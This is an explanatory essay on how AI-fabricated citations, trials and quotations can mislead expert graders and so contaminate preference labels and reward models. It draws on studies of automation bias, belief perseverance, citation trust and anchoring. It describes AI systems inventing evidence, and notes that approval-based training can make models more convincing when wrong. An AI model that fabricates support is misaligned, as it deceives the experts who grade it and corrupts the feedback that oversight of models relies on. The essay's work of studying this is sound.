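# How fabricated AI evidence can bias expert evaluators' later judgments

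## Expert grading, reward data and what counts as a contaminated judgment

AI systems sometimes fabricate support for a claim. They may cite a study nobody ran, a quotation nobody wrote, or a calculation or software test that never took place, or they may misstate what a real source says. The physicians, engineers and scientists whom AI companies pay to grade their models' outputs are among the people who encounter this fabricated support. Developers use those grades to train new models and to measure how good existing ones are.

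An expert who mistakes an invented study for a real one will probably grade the answer that cites it too generously. It is less obvious whether she will also grade other answers differently, whether she will still do so after being told the study never existed, and whether a model trained on her grades will learn the mistake.

Grading of this kind has become a sizeable business. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Wang, Zeng and colleagues argued in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) that models now take on harder tasks, and that useful feedback on those tasks requires people with deep knowledge of the field. They noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest models.

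### From an expert's opinion to a reward model

Expert judgments come in a few standard forms. An evaluator may score an output, write comments, or compare two outputs and say which is better. That choice is recorded as a preference label. She may also help write a rubric, a list of criteria that other people or a machine will later use to score outputs.

OpenAI runs a large current programme that uses several of these. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example responses to health questions. If the present network did all of that work, each physician reviewed about 2,700 responses on average, so a belief picked up early could affect many later judgments. The physicians judge whether a response is accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious, and they describe what a good one would do.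 OpenAI turns this feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, which its researchers use to measure models. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, executives said the physicians help train the health features as well as evaluate them, but neither account mentions a reward model.

Developers train a reward model on human judgments to score AI outputs, then use its scores to train another model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect preference labels and adjust the reward model until its scores predict them. A formula converts the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that an evaluator prefers one to the other. The reward model can then score far more outputs than any group of experts could read, and training pushes the second model toward whatever scores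 well.

The HelpSteer3 dataset documents the collection step in unusual detail. Wang and colleagues gathered about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Scientific questions went to people with a degree in a relevant subject, and programming questions to people with software engineering experience. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of responses. They either rejected both responses or graded their preference on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and they gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines encouraged them to check facts on the web and forbade them to use language models. The team then averaged the three labels that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those three differed too much.

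Other developers have used expert judgments in training differently. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model for medical accuracy, trained partly on hand-annotated samples and partly on pairs selected by another model. Annotators then supplied more preference labels to help it generalise. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), three internal-medicine physicians picked the best and worst of three model-written notes, and the developers used these picks to train the note-writing model directly, without a separate reward model. The physicians could also correct factual mistakes in the notes they preferred, so their factual beliefs could enter the training data through both their choices and their edits.

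An expert's error can also affect scores indirectly, through a rubric. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses rubric-based rewards to train health models, then tests them against rubrics that human experts wrote for individual cases. A language model does the scoring, but it only decides whether a response meets the experts' criteria. If an expert wrote a false fact into one of those criteria, the scoring model would apply it to every response to that case.

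Some proposals would eliminate grading as a separate step. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes turning a clinician's ordinary decision to accept, reject or modify an AI recommendation into a preference pair for a reward model. An accepted recommendation is treated as better than what the clinician would have done by default. The scheme gives more weight to clinicians it rates as more capable, which is sensible in general but unhelpful when a capable clinician has believed a fabricated trial. It also adds patient outcomes as they become available, which might eventually reveal that accepting a recommendation was a mistake.

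### A physician and two reports

Suppose a physician grades AI-written reports on drug safety. Report A warns that two common drugs interact dangerously and cites as proof a clinical trial that the AI made up. The physician finds the claim plausible and the citation looks normal, so she gives the report a high score and comments that it is well evidenced. She has accepted the fabricated support, meaning she treated it as real when she graded the report. This counts as acceptance whether or not she checked the citation. She might have searched for the trial, found a real one with a similar name, and stopped there.

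Next she grades report B, which correctly says that the two drugs do not interact. She marks it down for missing a risk she believes is documented. If her employer then wants a rubric for questions about these drugs, she may add a line requiring answers to warn of the interaction.

One false belief has now caused four errors in the data: a score for A that is too high, a score for B that is too low, a misleading comment, and a criterion that penalises correct answers. The invented citation appears only in report A, so someone who later audited the physician's work on report B would find only a good report with a poor grade and a confident explanation.

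Then a colleague tells her that the trial does not exist. The grades she has submitted stand unless someone withdraws them. Her later grades depend on how completely she can undo the belief.

### What makes a judgment contaminated

A contaminated judgment is a grade, choice or comment that is less accurate than the one the same evaluator would have given without seeing the fabricated evidence. Disagreement with a colleague or an official answer key doesn't establish contamination, because the evaluator might have been wrong anyway.

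Nobody can observe that comparison in a single person, since she cannot grade report B for the first time both with and without having read report A. Experimenters instead randomly assign evaluators to see the fabrication or not, then compare the two groups' average grades. This can show that the fabrication lowered report B's average grade by some amount, but not which individual grades it lowered. The physician cannot reliably tell by introspection whether hers was one of them.

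Ordinary error in expert grading is common enough to hide many contaminated judgments. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rank unlabelled pieces of work and justify their rankings in writing. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, even though each comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement is higher on narrower questions. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, a second software engineer gave the same verdict as the first on 85% of rubric criteria. In *MKA* (2026), where the rubrics called for objective checks such as computed values and required fields, agreement was almost total, at 0.996 on a statistic that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

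Experts often disagree, so a physician who disagrees with a colleague about report B has not necessarily been influenced by fabricated evidence. Contamination shifts judgments in a particular direction, on top of this ordinary disagreement. High agreement does not rule out contamination either, because if a rubric contains a wrong value, every rater who applies it carefully will reach the same wrong verdict.

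Averaging evaluators' labels reduces random error but does not remove a bias they share. Pooling works when evaluators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and answer through a sound interface, because their disagreements are then mostly random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out these conditions in *Position* and argued that real feedback often violates them. In two datasets, they found that even inconsistent answers were skewed in particular directions. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those were largely value judgments, which no trial could settle, so the figures are weak evidence of how often physicians get a drug interaction wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues' warning about consistency checks is more relevant to physicians.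 An annotator who always misreads a criterion in the same way will pass such a check, as would a physician who firmly believes in an interaction that does not exist.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to evidence against it, is a different problem, though the two can occur together. It may well explain why the physician accepted the trial in report A, but it does not explain why she marked down report B. Report B was also a machine's output, so she would have accepted it too if she were merely deferring to machines. She marked it down because of something she had come to believe. Automation bias was the more natural worry in *sudo L7*, where both engineers saw the automated graders' verdict whenever it was unanimous, before they confirmed or overturned it. A shared pull toward that verdict could account for some of their agreement.

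The accuracy condition keeps legitimate learning from counting as contamination. If the trial in report A were real and sound, reading about it would also change how the physician grades report B, and it should. Outside influence on a label is not a fault in itself, either. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately set out to change people's labels. Their participants compared short drives by a simulated vehicle. When the researchers displayed a calculation of how well each drive had gone, or trained participants to apply a particular standard, the choices moved close to that standard. Rewording the question also had an effect, but only in some settings. The researchers wanted labels that a learning algorithm could interpret correctly, and they kept what participants were meant to value the same throughout. The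 study is good evidence that labels depend on what the evaluator has just seen, at least in a simple game. Whether that dependence does harm depends on whether what the evaluator saw was true.

The definition gives an awkward result when an AI system invents a trial for an interaction that happens to be real. The physician grades report A too generously because she credits it with evidence it does not have, so that judgment is contaminated. Her later grades may become more accurate, because the invented trial has led her to a true belief. Under the definition, those later grades are not contaminated, even though she formed that belief from fabricated evidence.

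### How far a belief should fall back

Calling a belief "less accurate" requires a benchmark, and the rules of probability provide one. Suppose that before reading report A, the physician thinks the probability that the drugs interact is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. She then reads about the trial and judges that its result would be four times as likely if the interaction were real as if it were not. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by four, which gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. Her arithmetic is correct and her conclusion is reasonable given what she believes about the trial, but that belief is mistaken.

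Now she learns that the system invented the trial. If it was as likely to invent one for a true claim as for a false one, the invention is not evidence about the drugs either way, and her odds should return to 1 to 1. But a system that can cite a real trial is less likely to invent one, so the physician might judge invention half as likely when the claim is true. In that case she should halve her original odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33, and doubt the interaction more than she did before she opened the report.

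| Stage | Odds that the drugs interact | Probability | Chance she gives report B of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before report A | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trial accepted | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fabrication exposed, and uninformative | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fabrication exposed, and half as likely for a true claim | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Physician who comes only part of the way back | about 1.9 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

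A physician who stops at 0.65 keeps half of the original rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The residue is 0.15 over the more lenient benchmark and about 0.32 over the stricter one.

A small remaining shift in belief can make a large difference to a preference label. At 0.5, the physician has no reason on this point to prefer either report, and her choices across many such pairs would split. At 0.65, she has a reason to prefer A every time. If the label records only which report she chose, it is the same whether she was barely persuaded or certain.

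*Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) also gives the lenient benchmark a formal basis. It proves that belief after a retraction should equal belief without the retracted evidence, provided that whoever picked the item to check did so without regard to whether it was true. The result holds for ideal reasoners and for people with many of the usual biases. The researchers tested it using a box that held one "truth ball", either yellow or blue, and four "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants saw the colours of balls drawn from the box and estimated the chance that the truth ball was yellow. Sometimes they then learned that an earlier draw had been a noise ball. One yellow draw should raise the estimate from 50% to 60%, and learning that the draw was a noise ball should return it to 50%.

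Participants' estimates remained an average of 3.2 percentage points from where they would have been without the retracted draw. An ordinary new draw moved estimates by 7.4 points, so the remaining effect was small in absolute terms but large relative to the effect of a draw. These were online participants with no special expertise. They had no reason to care about the balls and nothing to remember, since the earlier draws were still on the screen. The study therefore tested whether people fully discount withdrawn evidence under nearly the easiest conditions possible. It did not test graders, and a physician has more knowledge to draw on but also more of an explanation to undo.

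The proviso about how items are picked matters when judging whether a residue is irrational. Suppose report A cites two trials, and an auditor checks both but announces only the fakes. If the auditor announces only one, the other has passed inspection, and the physician should trust it more than she did before. She may then reasonably stay well above 0.5. Gonçalves and colleagues make the general point that some apparent failures to respond to corrections could be sound reasoning about which corrections people get to hear.

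Doubt about the correction has a similar effect. If the physician thinks there is a 50% chance that her colleague is right about the trial, she should average 0.8 and 0.5, which gives 0.65. That is the right answer for her, although it would count as a residue in someone who accepted the correction. An experiment therefore has to establish that its participants believed the correction before it can count any remaining effect as bias.

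### The chain of premises

The concern about fabricated evidence and expert labels consists of a series of six claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Experts accept fabricated support. The physician might look for the trial, fail to find it, and mark report A down. An annotator who follows the HelpSteer3 guidelines and checks claims on the web has a fair chance of doing just that.
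2. Acceptance shifts their judgment of the output that contains it. The grade may hang on something else. In GDPval the commonest reason for experts to prefer the human's work was that the models had not fully followed the instructions, and a convincing citation does little for a report that answers the wrong question.
3. The shift outlasts exposure. She may go back to 0.5, or below it, as soon as her colleague tells her.
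4. The shift spreads to other outputs. It may do so through content, when the false fact becomes part of her standard for report B, or through trust, when report A changes how strictly she checks the same system's other work. If report B goes to a different physician, or concerns different drugs, the false fact has nowhere to go. Hiding which system wrote what should limit the effect of trust, although Patwardhan and colleagues conceded that their graders might have recognised some models by their style. Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.
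5. The shift enters the labels in a consistent direction. If a hundred experts each believe a different invented fact, their errors may largely cancel.
6. The reward model learns it. A handful of bad labels among 40,000 may leave no trace, or the model may find no feature of the text that goes with them.

Psychologists have studied parts of this sequence for decades under the names of anchoring, belief perseverance and the continued influence effect.

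The premise that a fabrication's influence persists after exposure matters only if the fabrication is exposed, and many may never be. If this one isn't, the physician's belief in the trial stays at 0.8, which distorts her labels more than any belief remaining after a correction would. Even if experts recovered fully once corrected, that would not remove the bias in those who were never corrected.

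Annotators' errors are also more likely to point in the same direction than separate errors would be, because annotators who judge the same pair read the same invented trial. Suppose five annotators compare reports A and B, which answer the same question, under the HelpSteer3 rules, where negative numbers favour A. Three accept the trial and answer −2, −2 and −1. Two look it up and answer +2 and +3. The filter keeps the three labels that agree most, which are the mistaken ones, and discards the other two as outliers. The remaining labels average −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the dataset records that report A is better. With only three annotators, answering −2, −2 and +3, the disagreement would have been too wide and the pair would have been dropped. The filter works well when one annotator is careless, but it doesn't protect against a fabrication that fools most of the panel.

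The full sequence holds only if every step does, though. If each step had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all six would hold about 26% of the time. No known experiment has followed experts who grade AI outputs through the whole sequence, so the evidence for each step comes from different people doing different tasks, some of them very different from a physician's evaluation of two reports.

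## Why experts accept fabricated support

Some AI fabrications get past people whose job includes catching them. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 100 apparently invented citations in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each of those papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analysed GPTZero's data. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. Many of the reviewers there presumably work on language models, so they almost certainly knew that models invent references.

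These are small fractions. The 53 NeurIPS papers are about 1% of those GPTZero scanned. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, and described such references as still relatively rare. The conference figures measure how often fabrications reach print, but the first premise is about how often experts accept the ones they encounter. The figures leave out every fabrication that reviewers caught and may include some that authors added after review. A reviewer who never looked at the reference list also did not accept a fabrication in the relevant sense, because it played no part in her verdict.

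Courts have many more recorded cases. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of legal decisions about AI-invented content at about 712 worldwide. By November 2026 the same database, maintained by the Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, held more than 2,000, as Hicks (2026) reported in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Most of those cases involve people representing themselves, so the total is poor evidence about experts. But lawyers get caught too. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had said he received the filing at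 the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

In court, the opposing side also has a motive to look up every cited case. The database counts fabrications that somebody exposed. A grading project usually has no opposing side, so when a physician grades an answer alone, nobody else is looking for fabrications.

Models can still fabricate support when they search real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. All of these figures lag behind the technology. People wrote the 2025 conference papers with models that have since been replaced, and part of the growth in the counts must come from more people using AI. The figures show that fabricated support keeps reaching professionals, but they don't measure how often the newest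 models produce it.

### What a check costs

Physicians in OpenAI's network reviewed roughly 2,700 responses each, on average. If a physician spent five minutes looking up each of three sources per response, the lookups alone would take 675 hours, or about 17 working weeks, not counting the time needed to judge the quality of the responses.

Checking citations turns up fewer fabrications as models improve. If one citation in 20 is invented, a physician who needs five minutes per check finds a fabrication every 100 minutes on average. If one in 500 is invented, she finds one about every 42 hours. Most people would stop checking well before then, and it would be hard to call them careless, since trusting every citation would be right 499 times out of 500. But when she trusts the invented one, her error enters the data as an expert's judgment.

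A failed search is also weak evidence that a citation is fabricated. The article may sit behind a paywall or in a journal that the search engine does not index, or the citation may be an inaccurate reference to a real source. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and, after conservative manual checking, classified only 30 as invented. One sign of invention was a reference to page 974 of a real proceedings volume, where no paper begins on that page. Someone has to open the volume to find that out. GPTZero used software to search the web and several academic databases for each citation, then had people verify whatever the software flagged. A physician who types a title into a search engine and finds nothing has checked far less thoroughly, and she may reasonably conclude that she searched badly.

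People seem to respond to this difficulty by deferring to the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users become more likely to follow an algorithm as its output becomes harder to corroborate. A grading project needs roughly the opposite, because developers hire experts for the questions that are hardest to check.

Fluent detail makes it easier to accept a claim without checking it. When a human colleague gives a trial's sample size, dose and confidence interval, she has probably read the trial, since inventing these details convincingly takes effort and risks her reputation. Readers are used to treating such detail as a sign of competence, but it is a much weaker sign when it comes from a language model, which can produce it as easily for a trial that never took place as for a real one. Experts may be especially vulnerable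 because they know what a good citation in their field looks like, and a well-made fake looks the same. Training on human approval can also make a model more convincing when it is wrong.

### Citations that nobody opens

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust when most readers don't look at them. The researchers recruited 303 people online and invited each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some of those who saw citations got links from a web search on the answer. Others got irrelevant links, drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

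Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The first citation accounted for most of the increase, and the difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than those with valid ones, after the researchers controlled for demographics.

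Ding and colleagues concluded that citations raise trust even when they are random, but the evidence for this is weaker than for their main result. In their statistical model, a valid citation raises trust by 0.39 points, but a random one raises it by only about 0.13 because the model subtracts 0.27 for randomness. Participants who had checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

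People seldom checked the citations, however. Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address as a check, and people still checked only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. If four peer reviewers each independently had a 10% chance of looking up a given reference, all four would skip it about 66% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the 10% figure comes from members of the public who earned two dollars for about 17 minutes' work. A physician grading a drug-safety report has more knowledge and more reason to care.

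Ding and colleagues' experiment probably understates the danger in one respect. A random link on an answer about the moon might lead to a page about mortgages, and readers could notice the mismatch from the address alone. But when a model invents a trial, the trial is on the right subject, so until somebody tries to find it, it resembles the experiment's valid citations more than its random ones.

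Preference votes show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to determine whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win (coefficient 0.29), and so were answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). On the study's normalised scale, one more unit of either kind is associated with a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

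Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to real pages, but the model had made up the connection between the page and its claim or had strayed from the page's content. These citations are fabricated support even though the pages exist. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Answers with many loosely relevant citations may have been better in ways the analysis did not account for, and the voters were ordinary users, not specialists. But a vote between two answers is the same kind of record as a preference label, and these voters appear to have given almost as much credit for a citation that did not support the claim as for one that did.

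Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that making people check a model's claims, the obvious remedy, can backfire. In their second study, people without expertise in the subject read long answers from GPT-4 and could research the claims online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. One group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

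A search that turns up nothing wrong should raise an expert's confidence in a claim, but only as far as such searches distinguish true claims from false ones. If a search finds something encouraging for 90% of true claims and 75% of false ones, an encouraging result multiplies the odds by 1.2, so an expert who began at 50% should end at about 55%. An expert who mistakes the search for verification may end at 90%. This mistake is easy to make with a fabricated trial because much of what surrounds the fabrication is real. The drugs and the journal exist, and other people have written about interactions between similar drugs. A physician would recognise more dead ends than Recchia and colleagues' participants did, but she would also find more real material that seems to fit.

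### Doctors with wrong advice in front of them

In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. A random half received sound recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received then marked the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

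The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). The groups identified the single most likely diagnosis correctly in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These figures cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, they lowered the average score on the cases that contained them by about 28 points, after adjustment. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did was probably larger still.

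But that gap overstates how much error the physicians accepted. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), treats a larger gap between the groups as stronger automation bias. The comparison group, however, had correct recommendations for every case, so a physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and worked alone would probably also have scored lower, on average, than a colleague who was given the right answer. Part of the 14-point gap therefore comes from the extra help the comparison group got. The trial had no third group without AI advice, which would have separated the effect of this help from that of accepting errors. It also had no untrained physicians, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, so it cannot show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough to prevent the bias. The second trial, *Mitigating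 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) produced much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

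| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong. The comparison is again between right and wrong advice, although even the least experienced readers would probably have got more than one image in five right on their own. The researchers made up the suggestions without using AI, and the 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. Readers' mistakes also had no consequences for patients. Sánchez therefore takes the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, not as an estimate of how often they follow it in practice. The run of ten good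 suggestions does resemble a grader's experience, since she may read many sound answers from a system before she sees one that cites an invented trial.

A smaller simulation also suggests that experience protects against AI-induced errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the more senior of two groups of radiology residents had 0.09 times the junior group's odds of making such an error. The study had only 20 residents, so the exact figure is unreliable.

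In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to diagnose five cases each, first alone, then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from a language model, and finally with the model's reasoning as well. The advice helped less experienced physicians overall. But when the correct disease was missing from the list, physicians often failed to improve and sometimes did worse than they had alone. Each physician had already recorded an unaided answer, so these declines look like acceptance of the model's errors rather than mistakes the physicians would have made anyway.

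In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4, including errors the model had made by itself. The radiologists' answers matched wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time when the advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 30% of the time when it was a step-by-step argument. When the advice was a ranked list of five possibilities with a short justification for each, their answers matched a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These figures are upper limits on acceptance, because they include radiologists who made the same mistake independently.

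Spitzer and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's explanations were correct, which is closer to the question of fabricated support. Radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often whether the explanation was right or wrong. With the ranked lists, they followed wrong diagnoses more often when the explanation was also wrong, but GPT-4 erred on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so a single odd case could account for that. Still, the results show no sign that radiologists systematically used bad explanations to spot wrong diagnoses. But those who saw step-by-step arguments were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Such arguments may help experts more than they mislead them, at least when the model is right 80% of the time.

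Physicians can make these mistakes without placing special trust in AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. If the same holds for grading, hiding that an AI wrote the report would do little to keep its invented trial from misleading the physician.

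None of these medical experiments used an invented study. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists a category with no evidence attached, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in diagnostic recommendations. The physicians were also trying to solve a case, whereas a grader looks for faults, which ought to make her more suspicious. Peer reviewers also look for faults, yet they let through fabrications in the conference papers. So experts can accept fabricated support, but nobody has measured how often they do so when grading.

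### Experts who ignore good advice

Much evidence, however, suggests that experts give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and compared their probability estimates with those that Bayes' rule would recommend. On average, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

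Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a result consistent with this account in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access did not simply copy its answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impressions, but the trial did not test that explanation.

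Experts can discount AI advice this heavily and still believe an invented trial, because the effect of advice depends on what other evidence they have. Suppose a radiologist sees an AI prediction that should multiply her odds in favour of its conclusion by nine, but she gives it half the weight it deserves. In log odds, half the weight means multiplying by three, the square root of nine. If her own reading puts the odds at 9 to 1 against the AI's conclusion, she should move to even odds, but she moves only to 3 to 1 against and overrules the AI. If the image is ambiguous and her own odds are even, she should move to 9 to 1 in favour, or 90%. She moves only to 3 to 1, or 75%, but still follows the AI.

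She has underweighted the AI both times, and a study of her average behaviour would find the same. But she follows it whenever she has no view of her own, even when it is wrong. Underweighting protects her on subjects she already knows well, but it helps least on the questions where she would need to rely on a citation.

Agarwal and colleagues found a second error that could make matters worse. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both relied on much of the same information. An expert who does this counts the same evidence twice when the AI agrees with her. Similarly, a physician who finds a drug interaction plausible and then reads an invented trial confirming it may treat the trial as separate evidence, even though the model invented it because the interaction was plausible.

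Averages also hide the difference between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's single diagnosis was wrong in a quarter of cases, and radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 28% of those, or about 7% of all cases. The radiologists rejected most of the bad advice and could fairly be called sceptical, but a grading project with similar rates would still have to deal with errors in about 7% of its cases.

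An AI's opinion also differs from evidence that an AI cites. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists an AI prediction, which the radiologists could discount because a machine had made it. An invented trial appears to be the work of human researchers who studied patients and published in a journal. A physician who ignores a chatbot's opinion of two drugs might still take a randomised trial of them seriously, and distrusting algorithms would not help her unless she also doubted that the trial existed. No experiment seems to have directly compared how AI opinions and AI-cited evidence affect experts.

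Experts grading an AI-written report also find it harder to be sceptical because they usually form their judgment while reading it. An expert can overrule a machine more easily if she already has an opinion, as the radiologist did in the first case. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgment.

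## Anchoring on an answer or score already seen

A recommendation that an expert sees before forming her own view may influence her even if she doesn't believe it. Psychologists call this anchoring. A person's estimate ends up too close to a number they saw beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people spin a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65.

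None of these people could have thought that the wheel was evidence about the United Nations. Fabricated support might likewise bias an expert who doubts it, because she has still seen the invented number. If report A cites an invented trial that found a 40% rise in serious bleeding, a physician who distrusts the figure might still find an honest estimate of 5% in another report suspiciously low. Scores can also act as anchors. A grader may see an automated verdict before she gives her own, as the engineers in *sudo L7* often did, or she may return to a score she gave before she knew the trial was invented.

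### Measuring the pull

One way to compare anchors across studies is to calculate a weight. This is the distance a judgment moves toward the anchor, divided by the distance between the anchor and the judgment the person would have made without it:

weight = (unanchored judgment − actual judgment) ÷ (unanchored judgment − anchor)

Suppose a grader working alone would give a report the fair grade of 8, but she sees a suggested grade of 5 and settles on 6.5. She has moved 1.5 of the 3 points toward the suggestion, so the suggestion's weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the suggestion and 1 if she had copied it. When experimenters show one group a high anchor and another a low one, they can estimate the weight by dividing the difference between the groups' answers by the difference between the anchors. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the answers differed by 20 and the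 anchors by 55, so the weight was 0.36.

A positive weight is sometimes correct. If the 5 came from a colleague who is as reliable as the grader and whose errors are unrelated to the grader's, averaging the two scores is the best policy, and that also gives a weight of 0.5. Experimenters use wheels and dice because the correct weight for a random number is zero.

### Why a number seen earlier might matter

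Tversky and Kahneman thought people start at the anchor and move away from it but stop too soon. Suppose a grader sees a 5 on work for which she would accept any grade from 7 to 9. She moves up from 5 and stops at 7, the first grade that seems acceptable. More effort or a rubric that narrows the acceptable range should bring her closer to 8. But if 5 already seems acceptable, she has no reason to move. In *Blind or Biased*, a review of anchoring in court, Englich (2006) therefore considers the account a poor explanation of the effect of plausible anchors.

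The insufficient-adjustment explanation has also fared poorly in recent tests. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate a 2006 study of how people adjust, one recorded as a failure and the other as mixed. The mixed replication found that anchoring itself was robust, so the doubt is more about the explanation than the effect.

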